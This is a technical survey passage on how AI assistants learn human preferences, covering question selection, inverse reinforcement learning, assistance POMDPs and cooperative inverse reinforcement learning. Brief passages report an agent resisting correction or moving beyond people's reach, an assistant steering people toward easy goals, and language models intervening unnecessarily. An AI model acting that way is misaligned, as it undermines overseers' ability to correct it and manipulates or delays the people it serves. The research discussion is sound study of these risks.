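Most of Boutilier's queries are standard gambles. The system asks whether the user would rather have outcome s for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the gamble has expected utility l, and a user who prefers s shows that u(s) is at least l. This scaling does not make utilities comparable between users. Boutilier acknowledges that averaging over utility functions needs further "calibration assumptions", and suggests that readers uneasy about this think of monetary value instead.

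### The value of a single question

The expected value of a query is the average increase in the expected utility of the best decision after the system receives the answer. This is the value of information from the first section, with the person's answers as the observations.

Suppose a shop's assistant can recommend a light laptop or a fast one. The customer is either a traveller or a gamer, and the assistant considers a traveller somewhat more likely.

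| Product | Utility for a traveller (probability 0.6) | Utility for a gamer (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light laptop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fast laptop | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

If the assistant doesn't ask anything, it should recommend the light laptop, which has an expected value of 0.62. It can ask whether weight or speed matters more, and customers of both types give the answer that fits them with probability 0.9. The assistant hears "weight" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. It is then about 93% sure that the customer is a traveller, and the light laptop's expected value rises to 0.852. It hears "speed" with probability 0.42, and should then recommend the fast laptop, which has an expected value of 0.743. The expected value with the question is 0.58 × 0.852 + 0.42 × 0.743 = 0.806, which is 0.186 more than without it. The assistant should ask if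 the penalty for asking is less than 0.186.

Suppose the assistant hears "weight" and could ask a second, equally reliable question whose errors are independent of the first. A contrary answer would cancel the first and return the belief to 0.6, where the light laptop is still the better choice, so the second question has no value on its own. After "speed", a second question is worth about 0.013. If each question carries a penalty of 0.02, an assistant that looks one question ahead stops after the first answer in both cases.

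### Why looking one question ahead can fail

Chajewska, Koller and Parr had earlier proposed this strategy, in which the agent asks the question with the highest immediate value and stops when no question is worth its penalty. Boutilier constructed a problem in which an agent using it asks nothing. The problem has seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the circle and dislikes the other four, and all six possible pairs are equally likely. The liked outcomes have utilities of about 0.95 and the disliked ones about 0.05. For each pair, there is a decision that produces one of its two outcomes at random. A seventh decision always produces the seventh outcome, which is worth about 0.75 to every user.

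Before the system has any answers, betting on one pair is worth only 0.35, so it should choose the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75. If it learns that the user likes the first outcome, two pairs remain possible. Betting on one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if the other is, for an average of 0.725, which is still less than 0.75. If the user does not like the first outcome, four pairs remain and betting is worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has zero value and the one-step strategy takes the safe outcome.

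However, two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. The system needs 2.67 questions on average when the answers are reliable. At Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, this reduces the 0.20 gain by about 0.05. The first growl in the tiger problem had no immediate value for the same reason.

### Continuous utilities and questions

The Bellman equation handles this case correctly, but Boutilier could not solve the equation with standard methods. Those methods store one value per state for each plan, which is impossible here because there are infinitely many possible utility functions. There are also infinitely many queries, since l can be any number between 0 and 1.

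The system represents the belief as a weighted mixture of boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit on every outcome's utility and treats all utility functions within those limits as equally likely. An answer about whether u(s), the utility of outcome s, exceeds a threshold l cuts a box in two at l and changes the weights of the pieces. This update is exact, but the number of boxes can double with every question, so the system discards boxes with very little weight. For each type of query, a quadratic function estimates the query's value from l and the limits of a single box. The system trains these functions in advance by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to sampled beliefs. To value a query for a mixture, it averages the boxes' values by weight.

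Boutilier's proof that this average is exact assumes that the value function of a mixture is the average of the value functions of its boxes. But the value function is convex, so the average can be too high. It is the value the system would get if it knew which box the user was in before choosing its next step. In the seven-outcome problem, each box corresponds to one pair. Ignoring discounting, the average gives questions about the safe outcome and the first outcome the same value, about 0.93, although only the question about the first outcome helps to find the pair.

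In a test with four outcomes and six decisions, training took about 3.3 hours, and the learned values had an average Bellman error of about 2.5%. Choosing the next question took a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier also trained the system on a problem with 20 outcomes and on an auction problem with 81 possible combinations of bids. The system generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In some runs of the seven-outcome problem, it kept asking after it had enough information to decide. Boutilier attributes these problems to the loose approximation of the value functions, though the averaging step could also cause them. He calls the results preliminary, and the error figures do not measure how good the final recommendations were.

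### Questions that are also recommendations

Many online shops ask about preferences by showing several products and observing which one the customer picks. The products can serve as recommendations or as a question. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) shows that these purposes do not conflict if customers always pick the product they like best, even though a product that few people want could reveal a lot about those who choose it.

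Let b_x be the belief after the customer picks x from a set S. As a recommendation, the set is worth the expected utility of what the customer picks:

EUS(S) = Σ_x Pr(x | S, b) EU(x, b_x).

As a question, it is worth the expected utility of the best product the system can recommend afterwards:

EPU(S) = Σ_x Pr(x | S, b) max_y EU(y, b_x).

EPU(S) is never smaller than EUS(S), because the system can always recommend the product that the customer picked. Now replace every product in S with the one the system would recommend to customers who pick it, and call the new set T(S). Each customer finds in T(S) the product they would have received after answering the original question, and may find something better. So EUS(T(S)) is at least EPU(S). If S* is the best set of recommendations of a given size, then for any other set S of that size

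EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*).

The best set of recommendations is therefore also the best question. The system can show this set at every step and let the customer decide when to stop. The result concerns only the next question, so the problem with looking one step ahead remains. A slightly weaker version holds when customers pick each wrong product with a small constant probability. When errors are more likely between products of similar utility, the best set of recommendations is only close to being the best question.

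The result also saves computation. With 506 products, Viappiani and Boutilier needed two weeks to find the best question directly and two days to find the best recommendation set. Applying T repeatedly to a starting set until it stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but this method can settle on a set that is not the best.

### Using symmetry

A phone system that books flights must find out where the caller wants to go, but its strategy need not depend on whether the likely destination is Paris or Tokyo. Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, use this symmetry to plan over longer sequences of questions. Their method applies when the states can be relabelled in any order without changing the rewards or probabilities, as long as the actions and observations are relabelled to match. The best type of action then depends only on the probabilities in the belief, regardless of which state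 has which probability. For example, if the system should confirm the first option when its belief is (0.9, 0.1), it should confirm the second when its belief is (0.1, 0.9).

Doshi and Roy's solver sorts the probabilities in each belief in descending order and plans only for the sorted beliefs. With n options, one sorted belief stands for up to n! others. They tested the method on simulated users with 5 to 50 possible goals. The system could ask an open question and hear the reply correctly half the time, ask for confirmation, or submit an answer for a reward of 100 if right and −200 if wrong. The method was several orders of magnitude faster than a standard solver and earned about the same reward. When both solvers were limited to 100 sampled beliefs, theirs needed only 11 and stayed near the optimum, while the standard solver got worse as the number of goals grew.

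In *Structured Parameter Elicitation*, Ko, Hsu and colleagues (2010) combine symmetry with a second kind of structure, in which each answer concerns only one small group of related preferences. The system can then keep a separate probability table for each group instead of a single table covering every combination of preferences. They compared their methods with SARSOP, a fast general-purpose solver, on simulated dialogues. The table gives the solving time in seconds, with the average reward in brackets.

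| Possible combinations of preferences | SARSOP | Separate tables | Separate tables and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,275 (32.2) | 126 (32.4) | 66 (32.7) |
| 2,401 | 7,549 (11.3) | 1,870 (25.8) | 2 (27.5) |
| 3,125 | 12,236 (−0.2) | 898 (5.9) | 51 (1.7) |
| About 9.8 million | Too large to load | 8,364 (0.8) | 132 (6.7) |

Symmetry is a strong assumption about what people want. Cake or Death violates it because the agent can produce three units under one utility function and only one under the other. Doshi and Roy suggest that a symmetric model may be a reasonable approximation when some mistakes are only slightly worse than others.

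### Asking about what the person is experiencing

All these models assume a question is equally hard to answer whenever the system asks it. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) drops this assumption. Someone in a warm room in July can say fairly accurately how much money would make one more degree acceptable, but will find the same question hard in January. In the paper's model, answers become less accurate and more burdensome to give the further the question is from anything the user has recently experienced. Perrault and Boutilier prove that the problem is still a POMDP, with a hidden state that contains both the visible situation and the reward function. But the system can no longer separate asking from acting, because it may have to bring about a situation before it can usefully ask about it.

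The experiment simulated users of a home heating and cooling system over 1,000 hours, with real temperature data from Austin, Texas. Each hour, the system considered asking one question, which compared the likely results of its two best actions. Rewards are in dollars, after subtracting the penalties for asking.

| Strategy | Total reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if the question's value exceeds its penalty | 892.1 | 64.6 |
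| Ask every hour | 663.9 | 48.0 |
| Ask every hour until 200 questions | 861.0 | 55.0 |
| Leave heating and cooling off | 514.2 | 57.3 |
| Know the preferences from the start | 1,248.4 | 124.6 |

The first strategy asked roughly 180 questions and spread them out. With discounting, it was the only one of the three questioning strategies in the table that did better than leaving the system off. In a longer test that moved from winter to summer and back, it asked more when summer began but not when winter returned, since it had already learned the user's winter preferences. The simulation assumes that recent experience makes answers more accurate, so these results do not show whether this is true of people.

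### Doing without a prior

The Bayesian methods above need a prior over utility functions, and a designer may have no good basis for one. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use only the set U of utility functions that are consistent with the user's answers. The maximum regret of an option x is the most utility the user could lose by getting x instead of their best option:

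MR(x, U) = max over u in U and options x′ of [ u(x′) − u(x) ].

The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and keeps asking until that regret falls below a chosen threshold. One strategy always asks about the utility with the widest range, and each answer halves that range. If there are n unknown utilities and the initial uncertainty adds up to m, this strategy brings the regret down to ε after at most n log₂(m/ε) questions. Another strategy asks only about the current recommendation and the option that would make the user regret it most. Boutilier and colleagues found that it works much better in practice, although it lacks the first strategy's guarantee.

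The light laptop has a maximum regret of 0.6, if the customer is a gamer, and the fast one has a maximum regret of 0.5, if the customer is a traveller. The regret method therefore recommends the fast laptop, while the Bayesian method recommends the light one. If 99% of customers were travellers, the regret method would still recommend the fast laptop, whose expected utility would be 0.404 compared with 0.893 for the light one, because it ignores how common each type of customer is. The Bayesian method takes this into account but doesn't guarantee the lowest maximum regret, so the occasional gamer loses 0.6.

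Boutilier and colleagues argue that the guarantee matters in areas such as procurement, where clients want assurance that they could not have saved much more. They also argue that the usual complaint that minimax regret is too cautious is largely unfounded here, because a few questions can often reduce the regret to almost nothing. Unreliable answers are a harder problem. The method treats each answer as a hard constraint, so one mistake can rule out the user's true utility function, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

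### Language models that ask

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tests whether language models can identify when a question is necessary. Its rule needs no prior. If some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the model should take it, which corresponds to stopping at zero regret. If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask. If the user's requirements are impossible to meet, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

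On 4,320 tasks, which included scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were unnecessary interventions on tasks where it should have just acted, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. Li and colleagues also paired similar tasks so that only one in each pair required intervention. Astra got both right in 76.7% of these pairs, and in 98.3% when the prompt spelled out what the response had to contain. Much of its unnecessary intervention therefore depended on the wording of the prompt. Each preference task left out only one comparison, so these tasks do not test how well a model plans a long series of questions.

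*BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions using Bayesian experimental design, which favours the question expected to reveal most about the hidden quantity, in this case a paragraph describing a user's taste in films. In a test with 200 such profiles, where a language model played the users and gave the ratings, its film recommendations were rated higher than those of an entropy-based method and those of a model that made up its own questions. The most informative question may not be the most valuable, since it may concern a detail that would not change the recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier note that choosing questions by their effect on the decision can often do better than reducing uncertainty for its own sake.

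### Acting before the answer arrives

Sometimes the agent must act before it can learn anything about what the person wants. If a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, a host who brews tea before the guest has spoken gets the drink right half the time, while one who only boils the water can still make either. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models such situations as delayed specification games, in which the person reveals the true reward function at some later time and the agent cannot learn anything about it before then.

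They show that the agent should balance the average reward it earns while it waits against how well it will be able to pursue whichever reward function it is eventually given. If the person reveals the reward function with probability p at each step, the agent can ignore the hidden state until then and solve an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

and discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here E[R(s)] is the average reward in state s over the possible reward functions, and E[V*(s)] is the average of the best value the agent could achieve from s if it knew the true one. When an answer is likely to come soon, the second term matters more and the agent keeps its options open.

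Turner and colleagues used this criterion to score two agents in small grid environments, revealing the true reward function after ten steps. One agent only pursued a stated goal. The other was also penalized for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. In an environment where the direct route pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, the second agent scored higher for 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In another, where an agent can bump into a walking person, it scored higher for only 493. They could not explain the difference.

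They warn that an agent that values its future options may prevent people from correcting it, or may move too far away for people to reach it. Their model rules this out because the person's answer always arrives at a time the agent cannot influence.

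## How does the agent learn preferences from behaviour?

A host may not need to ask what a guest wants to drink. If the guest walks towards the shelf with the tea on it, that is evidence that they want tea, though they might only be stretching their legs. In a POMDP, the guest's movement is an observation, just as an answer to a question would be. To learn from it, the assistant needs an observation model that covers the person's everyday actions as well as their answers.

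### The noisily rational person

The most common observation model assumes that people usually do what serves their aims and make small mistakes more often than large ones. Let Q(s, a, θ) be the total reward that a person with preference parameter θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A noisily rational person, also called Boltzmann-rational after a formula from statistical physics, takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ):

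P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a*, θ)), with the sum over all available actions a*.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

Suppose the guest stands in the middle of a long counter, with the tea three steps to the left and the coffee three steps to the right. Each step has a reward of −1. For a guest who wants tea, Q is −3 for a step to the left and −5 for a step to the right, because they would have to come back. If β is 0.2, this guest steps left with probability

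exp(−0.6) / (exp(−0.6) + exp(−1)) = 0.60.

If β is 0.2, a guest who wants tea steps left with probability 0.60, and one who wants coffee does so with probability 0.40. If β is 2, these probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. Each step left therefore multiplies the odds of tea by exp(2β), which is about 1.5 when β is 0.2 and 55 when β is 2.

| What the assistant knows | Belief in tea, β = 0.2 | Belief in tea, β = 2 |
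|---|---|---|
| Even odds, no steps yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even odds, one step left | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Even odds, two steps left | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| Even odds, two steps left and one right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Tea at 0.05 beforehand, one step left | 0.07 | 0.74 |

Only the difference between the two counts matters, as in the tiger problem. A growl in that problem is as informative as a step here when β is about 0.87. The last row shows the danger of a high β. After one step, an assistant that had given coffee a 95% probability now considers it unlikely, even though the person might only have been making a detour to fetch a spoon. A later section covers assistants that overestimate how rational people are.

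β and Q appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. The assistant therefore cannot tell a careless guest with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. This means that watching people does not give the assistant the common scale of utilities that Cake or Death required.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

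Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the learner has a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observed action:

P(θ | observed actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

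The table above is a small case of this, with two candidate reward functions. The agent keeps a whole distribution partly because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For instance, if every outcome had a reward of zero, every action would be optimal, including the guest's walk to the tea. But a guest with this reward function would step at random. At β = 2, a guest who wants tea is nearly four times as likely as this indifferent guest to take two steps to the left.

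To compute Q, the learner has to solve the person's decision problem for every candidate θ, which takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. According to *AvE* (2020), research on assistance has nevertheless focused on inferring the person's goal from their ongoing actions, using Bayesian inference and inverse reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a belief about what the person wants, but an assistant must also decide what to do while that belief is still uncertain and the person is still acting.

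### Hidden-goal decision processes

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) put both tasks into one model, the hidden-goal MDP. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and keeps it throughout the episode. The person and the assistant then take turns to act until they reach the goal or run out of time. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. Both act to maximise the same total reward.

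The model represents the person as a fixed policy π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s, so the assistant treats the person as part of the environment. When the assistant opens a door and the person walks through it, the two events form a single transition in the model. The assistant would face an ordinary MDP if it knew the person's goal, but it doesn't, so it faces a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state. After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule as before, with π(a | s, g) as the observation model.

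The person's policy need not be optimal, but the assistant has to know it or learn it. Fern and colleagues start with the Boltzmann formula, treat its estimate as a certain number of earlier observations, and add the person's real actions to these. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally short and the starting estimate counts as 10 observations, 5 for each route. If the person then takes the upper route 10 times in a row, the assistant's estimate for that route rises from 0.5 to 15/20 = 0.75. The assistant can therefore be useful before it has observed the person, and it gradually adapts to habits that the rational model cannot predict.

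Fern and colleagues compare this assistant to a secretary who learns the boss's habits in order to help the boss rather than imitate them. They also assume that the person ignores the assistant's beliefs, so their model cannot represent someone who takes a detour to make their goal obvious.

### The doorman experiment

Twelve graduate students in computer science tested the model in a simple game. The player starts in the centre of a grid of 49 squares and has to fetch an object such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors. The player must open a door before walking through it, and opening one has a reward of −1. After each of the player's actions, the assistant may open one door. Opening the wrong door does no harm, so the assistant always opens one.

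Finding the optimal policy of such a POMDP takes too long during a game, and in the worst case hidden-goal problems are as hard as POMDPs in general. Fern and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates how well each of its actions would work if that were the goal, then averages the estimates, weighting each goal by how likely it believes that goal to be. The assistant makes these estimates as if all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so it ignores the value of gathering information. The shortcut works here because the player's moves quickly reveal the goal, whatever the assistant does.

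With the better of two versions of this method, players needed 339 actions where optimal play without help would have taken 750, an average saving of 55%. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%, because the player always opens the first door. The comparison assumes perfect play without the assistant, so it probably understates the help that real players received. The assistant also saved about half the actions when players took roundabout routes.

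In a second test, Fern and colleagues predicted which folder a computer user wanted to reach, using a simulated user and 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. An existing program suggested three folders only once per request, so it could not use a rejected suggestion as evidence about the goal. It took an average of 1.37 clicks per request. The hidden-goal assistant used that evidence to revise its suggestions whenever the user ignored them. It also considered all 226 folders instead of only those in the user's history and their parent folders. It took an average of 1.23 clicks.

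### Helping someone wash their hands

Doorman players know what they want and how to get it, but someone with dementia may stand at a sink with the water running and not remember what comes next. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a system called COACH that watches such a person through a camera above the sink and gives spoken or video prompts when needed. The goal is fixed and known. The hidden state consists of the current step of the task, what the person is doing, and three facts about their mind: how severe their dementia is, whether they are aware of what they are doing, and what kind of prompt they respond to.

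The model has 207,360 states and 25 actions, and the designers set its probabilities by hand. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Prompts reduce the reward because they can make people feel less independent, and they reduce it more if they are very detailed or the person didn't need them. Calling a caregiver reduces it much more if the person is aware or would respond to a prompt. How much help the system should give therefore depends on its beliefs about the person.

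In one trial, a woman rinsed her hands without soap and began to dry them. After 31 seconds the system gave a short spoken prompt to use the soap. When she did not react, its belief shifted towards her needing more detailed prompts, and it played a video. She ignored this too, and after about 70 seconds the system called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap.

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with six residents of a care facility in Toronto, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. Two-week periods with only a caregiver alternated with two-week periods with COACH, so the researchers could check whether an improvement disappeared when they removed COACH.

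The table shows averages per trial for each resident.

| Resident | Steps without caregiver's help, out of 5: caregiver only | With COACH | Interactions with caregiver: caregiver only | With COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| S1 (severe dementia) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |

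Among the five residents with moderate dementia, independent steps rose by 11% and interactions with the caregiver fell by about 60%. The paper also gives 66% in one place, but this doesn't match the individual figures. Nearly all of the drop in interactions came from S4 and S5. S8, the woman in the trial above, almost always ignored the machine's prompts to use soap but responded to a human voice. COACH did not carry over any belief about her responsiveness from one day to the next, so it had to learn this again each time.

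The study design makes it hard to tell how much the prompts themselves achieved. In the periods without COACH, the caregiver stayed with the residents and helped whenever she thought it necessary. When COACH was running, she left the room and helped only if the system called her or she felt she had to step in. This change alone may have reduced her interactions with the residents. The system gave 299 prompts, of which 152 were false alarms, and residents completed only 30 steps in response to a prompt. Most false alarms concerned soap, and more than half of these came after the resident had finished. Mihailidis and colleagues attribute these late prompts to the belief update, which the designers had built to drift slowly from "finished" back to "hands not washed".

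Hoey and colleagues also compared the POMDP policy with simpler rules on simulated users. The POMDP policy earned an average reward of 4.8, while handwritten thresholds on the belief earned 4.6 and a policy that acted as if the most probable state were the true one earned 2.9. A policy given the hidden state earned 7.9. The POMDP's lead over the simpler rules was not statistically significant.

### The assistance POMDP

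In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameter θ. Both can act in the world, and the person can answer questions or get on with the task. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues examine what the assistant should do when the person's policy is fixed. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), they show that finding the assistant's best response is then equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, called the assistance POMDP.

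To see why, let a be the assistant's action, h the person's action, and π(h | s, θ) the person's policy. The assistant does not control h, but it can average over it:

- The probability of moving from s to s′ becomes Σ π(h | s, θ) T(s, a, h, s′), with the sum over all h.
- The expected reward becomes Σ π(h | s, θ) R(s, a, h, θ).
- The assistant observes h and the new state s′.

The assistant is now the only decision maker, and θ is the only hidden part of the state if the assistant can see everything else. θ now affects how the state changes, but only through the person's action h. Once the assistant has seen h, the new state adds no evidence about θ, so the assistant updates its belief by weighting each value of θ by π(h | s, θ), as in a hidden-goal MDP. The person can still react to the assistant's actions, including its questions, as long as the state records those actions.

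The human policy can come from the Boltzmann formula or from data, as in *AssistanceZero*, which uses a model that learns to imitate people. Either way, the assistant's behaviour is optimal only for people who follow that policy. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), for example, assistants that ignored that people were still learning their own preferences sometimes did worse than no assistant.

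Shah and colleagues contrast this approach with reward learning, in which an agent first learns a reward function from human feedback and then optimises it. If the person gives all their feedback before the agent's first action in the world, the two approaches can lead to the same behaviour. They differ when learning and acting can overlap. One of their examples is a robot that must bake a pie for a person who is busy and cannot yet say which filling she prefers.

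Suppose the person is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Making the dough, adding the filling, baking and asking each take one step, and the person is unavailable for the first three steps.

- A robot that learns first waits for three steps, asks, and then makes the dough, fills the pie and bakes it. The pie is ready on the seventh step, which is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53.
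- A robot that guesses bakes a pie by the third step, but it is right only a third of the time, which is worth 0.9² / 3 = 0.27.
- An assistant that solves the POMDP makes the dough while it waits, since every pie needs dough. It then asks, fills the pie and bakes it by the sixth step, which is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

The assistant's plan depends on an answer it has not yet received. If the person were going to be away for 11 steps or more, the assistant should guess by the same calculation, because the discounted value of the right pie would fall below 0.27.

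Shah and colleagues also describe how the assistant asks only about preferences that affect what it is going to do. Suppose it might find worms in the apples and doesn't know whether the person wants bad apples in the compost or in the bin. A robot that must learn the whole reward function in advance has to ask about this, while the assistant can wait to see whether the person wants an apple pie and whether there are any worms. The assistant also learns from what the person does for her own purposes. If she starts to wash cherries, it may not need to ask about the pie filling.

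The assistant needs a list of possible fillings to learn this way. It cannot come to believe the person wants rhubarb if its prior gives rhubarb a probability of zero.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, propose open-universe assistance games for cases where the designer cannot write such a list. They replace the single parameter θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A person who asks for cake ingredients may later add that the cake must serve twelve people and contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

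This change drops the assumption that the assistant cannot influence what the person wants. If the assistant's questions can add goals, maximising this reward gives it a reason to suggest goals that are easy to satisfy, such as candles for the cake. This resembles the child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Ma and colleagues do not solve the game exactly, and their experiments do not test for this incentive.

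GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) uses a language model for each part of inferring a person's goals. After each round of conversation, the model proposes sets of goals that would fit what the person has said, including goals they have only implied, and removes sets that no longer seem likely. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. GOOD calculates the share of comparisons each set wins and acts on the sets whose share is high and has little uncertainty. It can ask the person about the other sets.

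These shares are not a belief in the POMDP sense. If three sets had probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the model judged every pair correctly, the most likely set would win all its comparisons and get a share of 1, although it would probably be wrong. The ranking would be right, but the assistant could not use the shares to calculate whether another question was worth asking. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal.

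The tests of GOOD covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming tasks. Language models simulated users from written profiles and also graded the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD scored as well as or better than assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, but it cost somewhat more per round. Because this compares the best of several configurations, it may overstate GOOD's performance. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the grading penalised systems that did not display their goals, so the other assistants had little chance of scoring well. In a small check, human graders' scores correlated with the language model's at 0.99 for shopping carts and 0.85 for robot actions.

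A separate test used 30 multiple-choice questions to measure how well each method picks the right candidate. When the list contained rephrasings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded in about 60% of cases. When the model generated the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, slightly less often than a model that simply answered the question.

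## What changes when the person is trying to be understood?

The assistants in the previous section treat the person's policy as fixed. But a guest who sees the host hesitate between tea and coffee may point at the tea, or reach for it sooner than necessary. The guest does this partly to be understood, and a host who realises this can learn more from the gesture.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second player. Their assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has the following parts:

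- a set S of states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for each player, with h for the person's action and a for the assistant's;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, h, s′);
- a set Θ of preference parameters, and a reward function R(s, a, h, θ) that gives both players the same reward;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor.

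At the start, only the person learns θ, which stays fixed throughout. At each step, the person and the assistant both see the state, act, and see what the other did.

The assistant's objective is to maximise the person's reward, which is different from adopting the person's reward function as its own. A robot that learned from someone's mornings that she wants coffee, and then adopted her reward function, would want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish the assistance game from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for an employee who has other desires. In an assistance game, the players differ only in what they know and can do.

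The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose the assistant chooses its actions according to its belief b about θ. For a person with parameter θ, the value of an action h is then

Q(s, b, h, θ) = E[ R(s, a, h, θ) + γ V(s′, b′, θ) ],

where b′ is what the assistant believes after it has seen h. The action affects the present reward, the next state and the assistant's belief. If a better-informed assistant will be more helpful later, the person may do best to choose an action with a slightly lower reward now. The assistant has the same reason to learn as any POMDP agent, since information lets it earn more reward. Neither player receives a bonus for teaching or learning, so the person has no reason to give up reward for a lesson that would not change what the assistant does.

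### One planner for two players

Players with different information can end up in an endless regress, in which the assistant reasons about what the person believes about the assistant's belief, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, an idea that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). Because the coordinator does not know θ, it gives the person a rule δ that names an action for every possible θ, and the person takes the action listed for their own θ. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator gives it an action directly.

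The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP:

- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states.
- An action is a pair (δ, a), which consists of a rule for the person and an action for the assistant.
- The observation is the person's action h = δ(θ), together with the new state.
- The reward is R(s, a, δ(θ), θ).

The belief update only has to remove the values of θ that the person's action rules out:

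b′(θ) = b(θ) / Σ b(θ*) if δ(θ) = h, and 0 otherwise, with the sum over all θ* for which δ(θ*) = h.

If the person follows the rule "step left for tea, right for coffee", the agent can rule out coffee after one step left. As in an assistance POMDP, the new state adds no further evidence about which drink the person wants.

Every pair of policies for the two players corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected reward, so the coordinator's best plan gives the best pair. As in any POMDP, that plan depends only on the current belief, which here consists of the state s and the distribution over θ. The assistant can compute this distribution because it sees everything the coordinator sees. Its belief about θ is therefore a sufficient statistic, and there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on s and this belief, and the person's actions depend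 only on s, the assistant's belief and θ.

A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, called the proof of this result "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer objected that the assistant could not simulate a coordinator whose choices include a rule for the person. But the rule depends only on what both players have seen, so the assistant can work out the whole rule without knowing which entry applies.

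In games where both players keep making private observations, the hidden state must also include their histories. Here the only private information is the person's preferences, which never change, so the hidden state stays small. The number of possible rules still grows exponentially with the number of preference parameters. A later section covers how to avoid searching through all of them.

### Paperclips and staples

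Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees this and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The assistant cannot learn anything more after the person's turn, so it needs only the average of θ under its belief to choose what to make. If this average is m, making 50 of each is worth 50, and the other two options are worth 90m and 90(1 − m). The assistant should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

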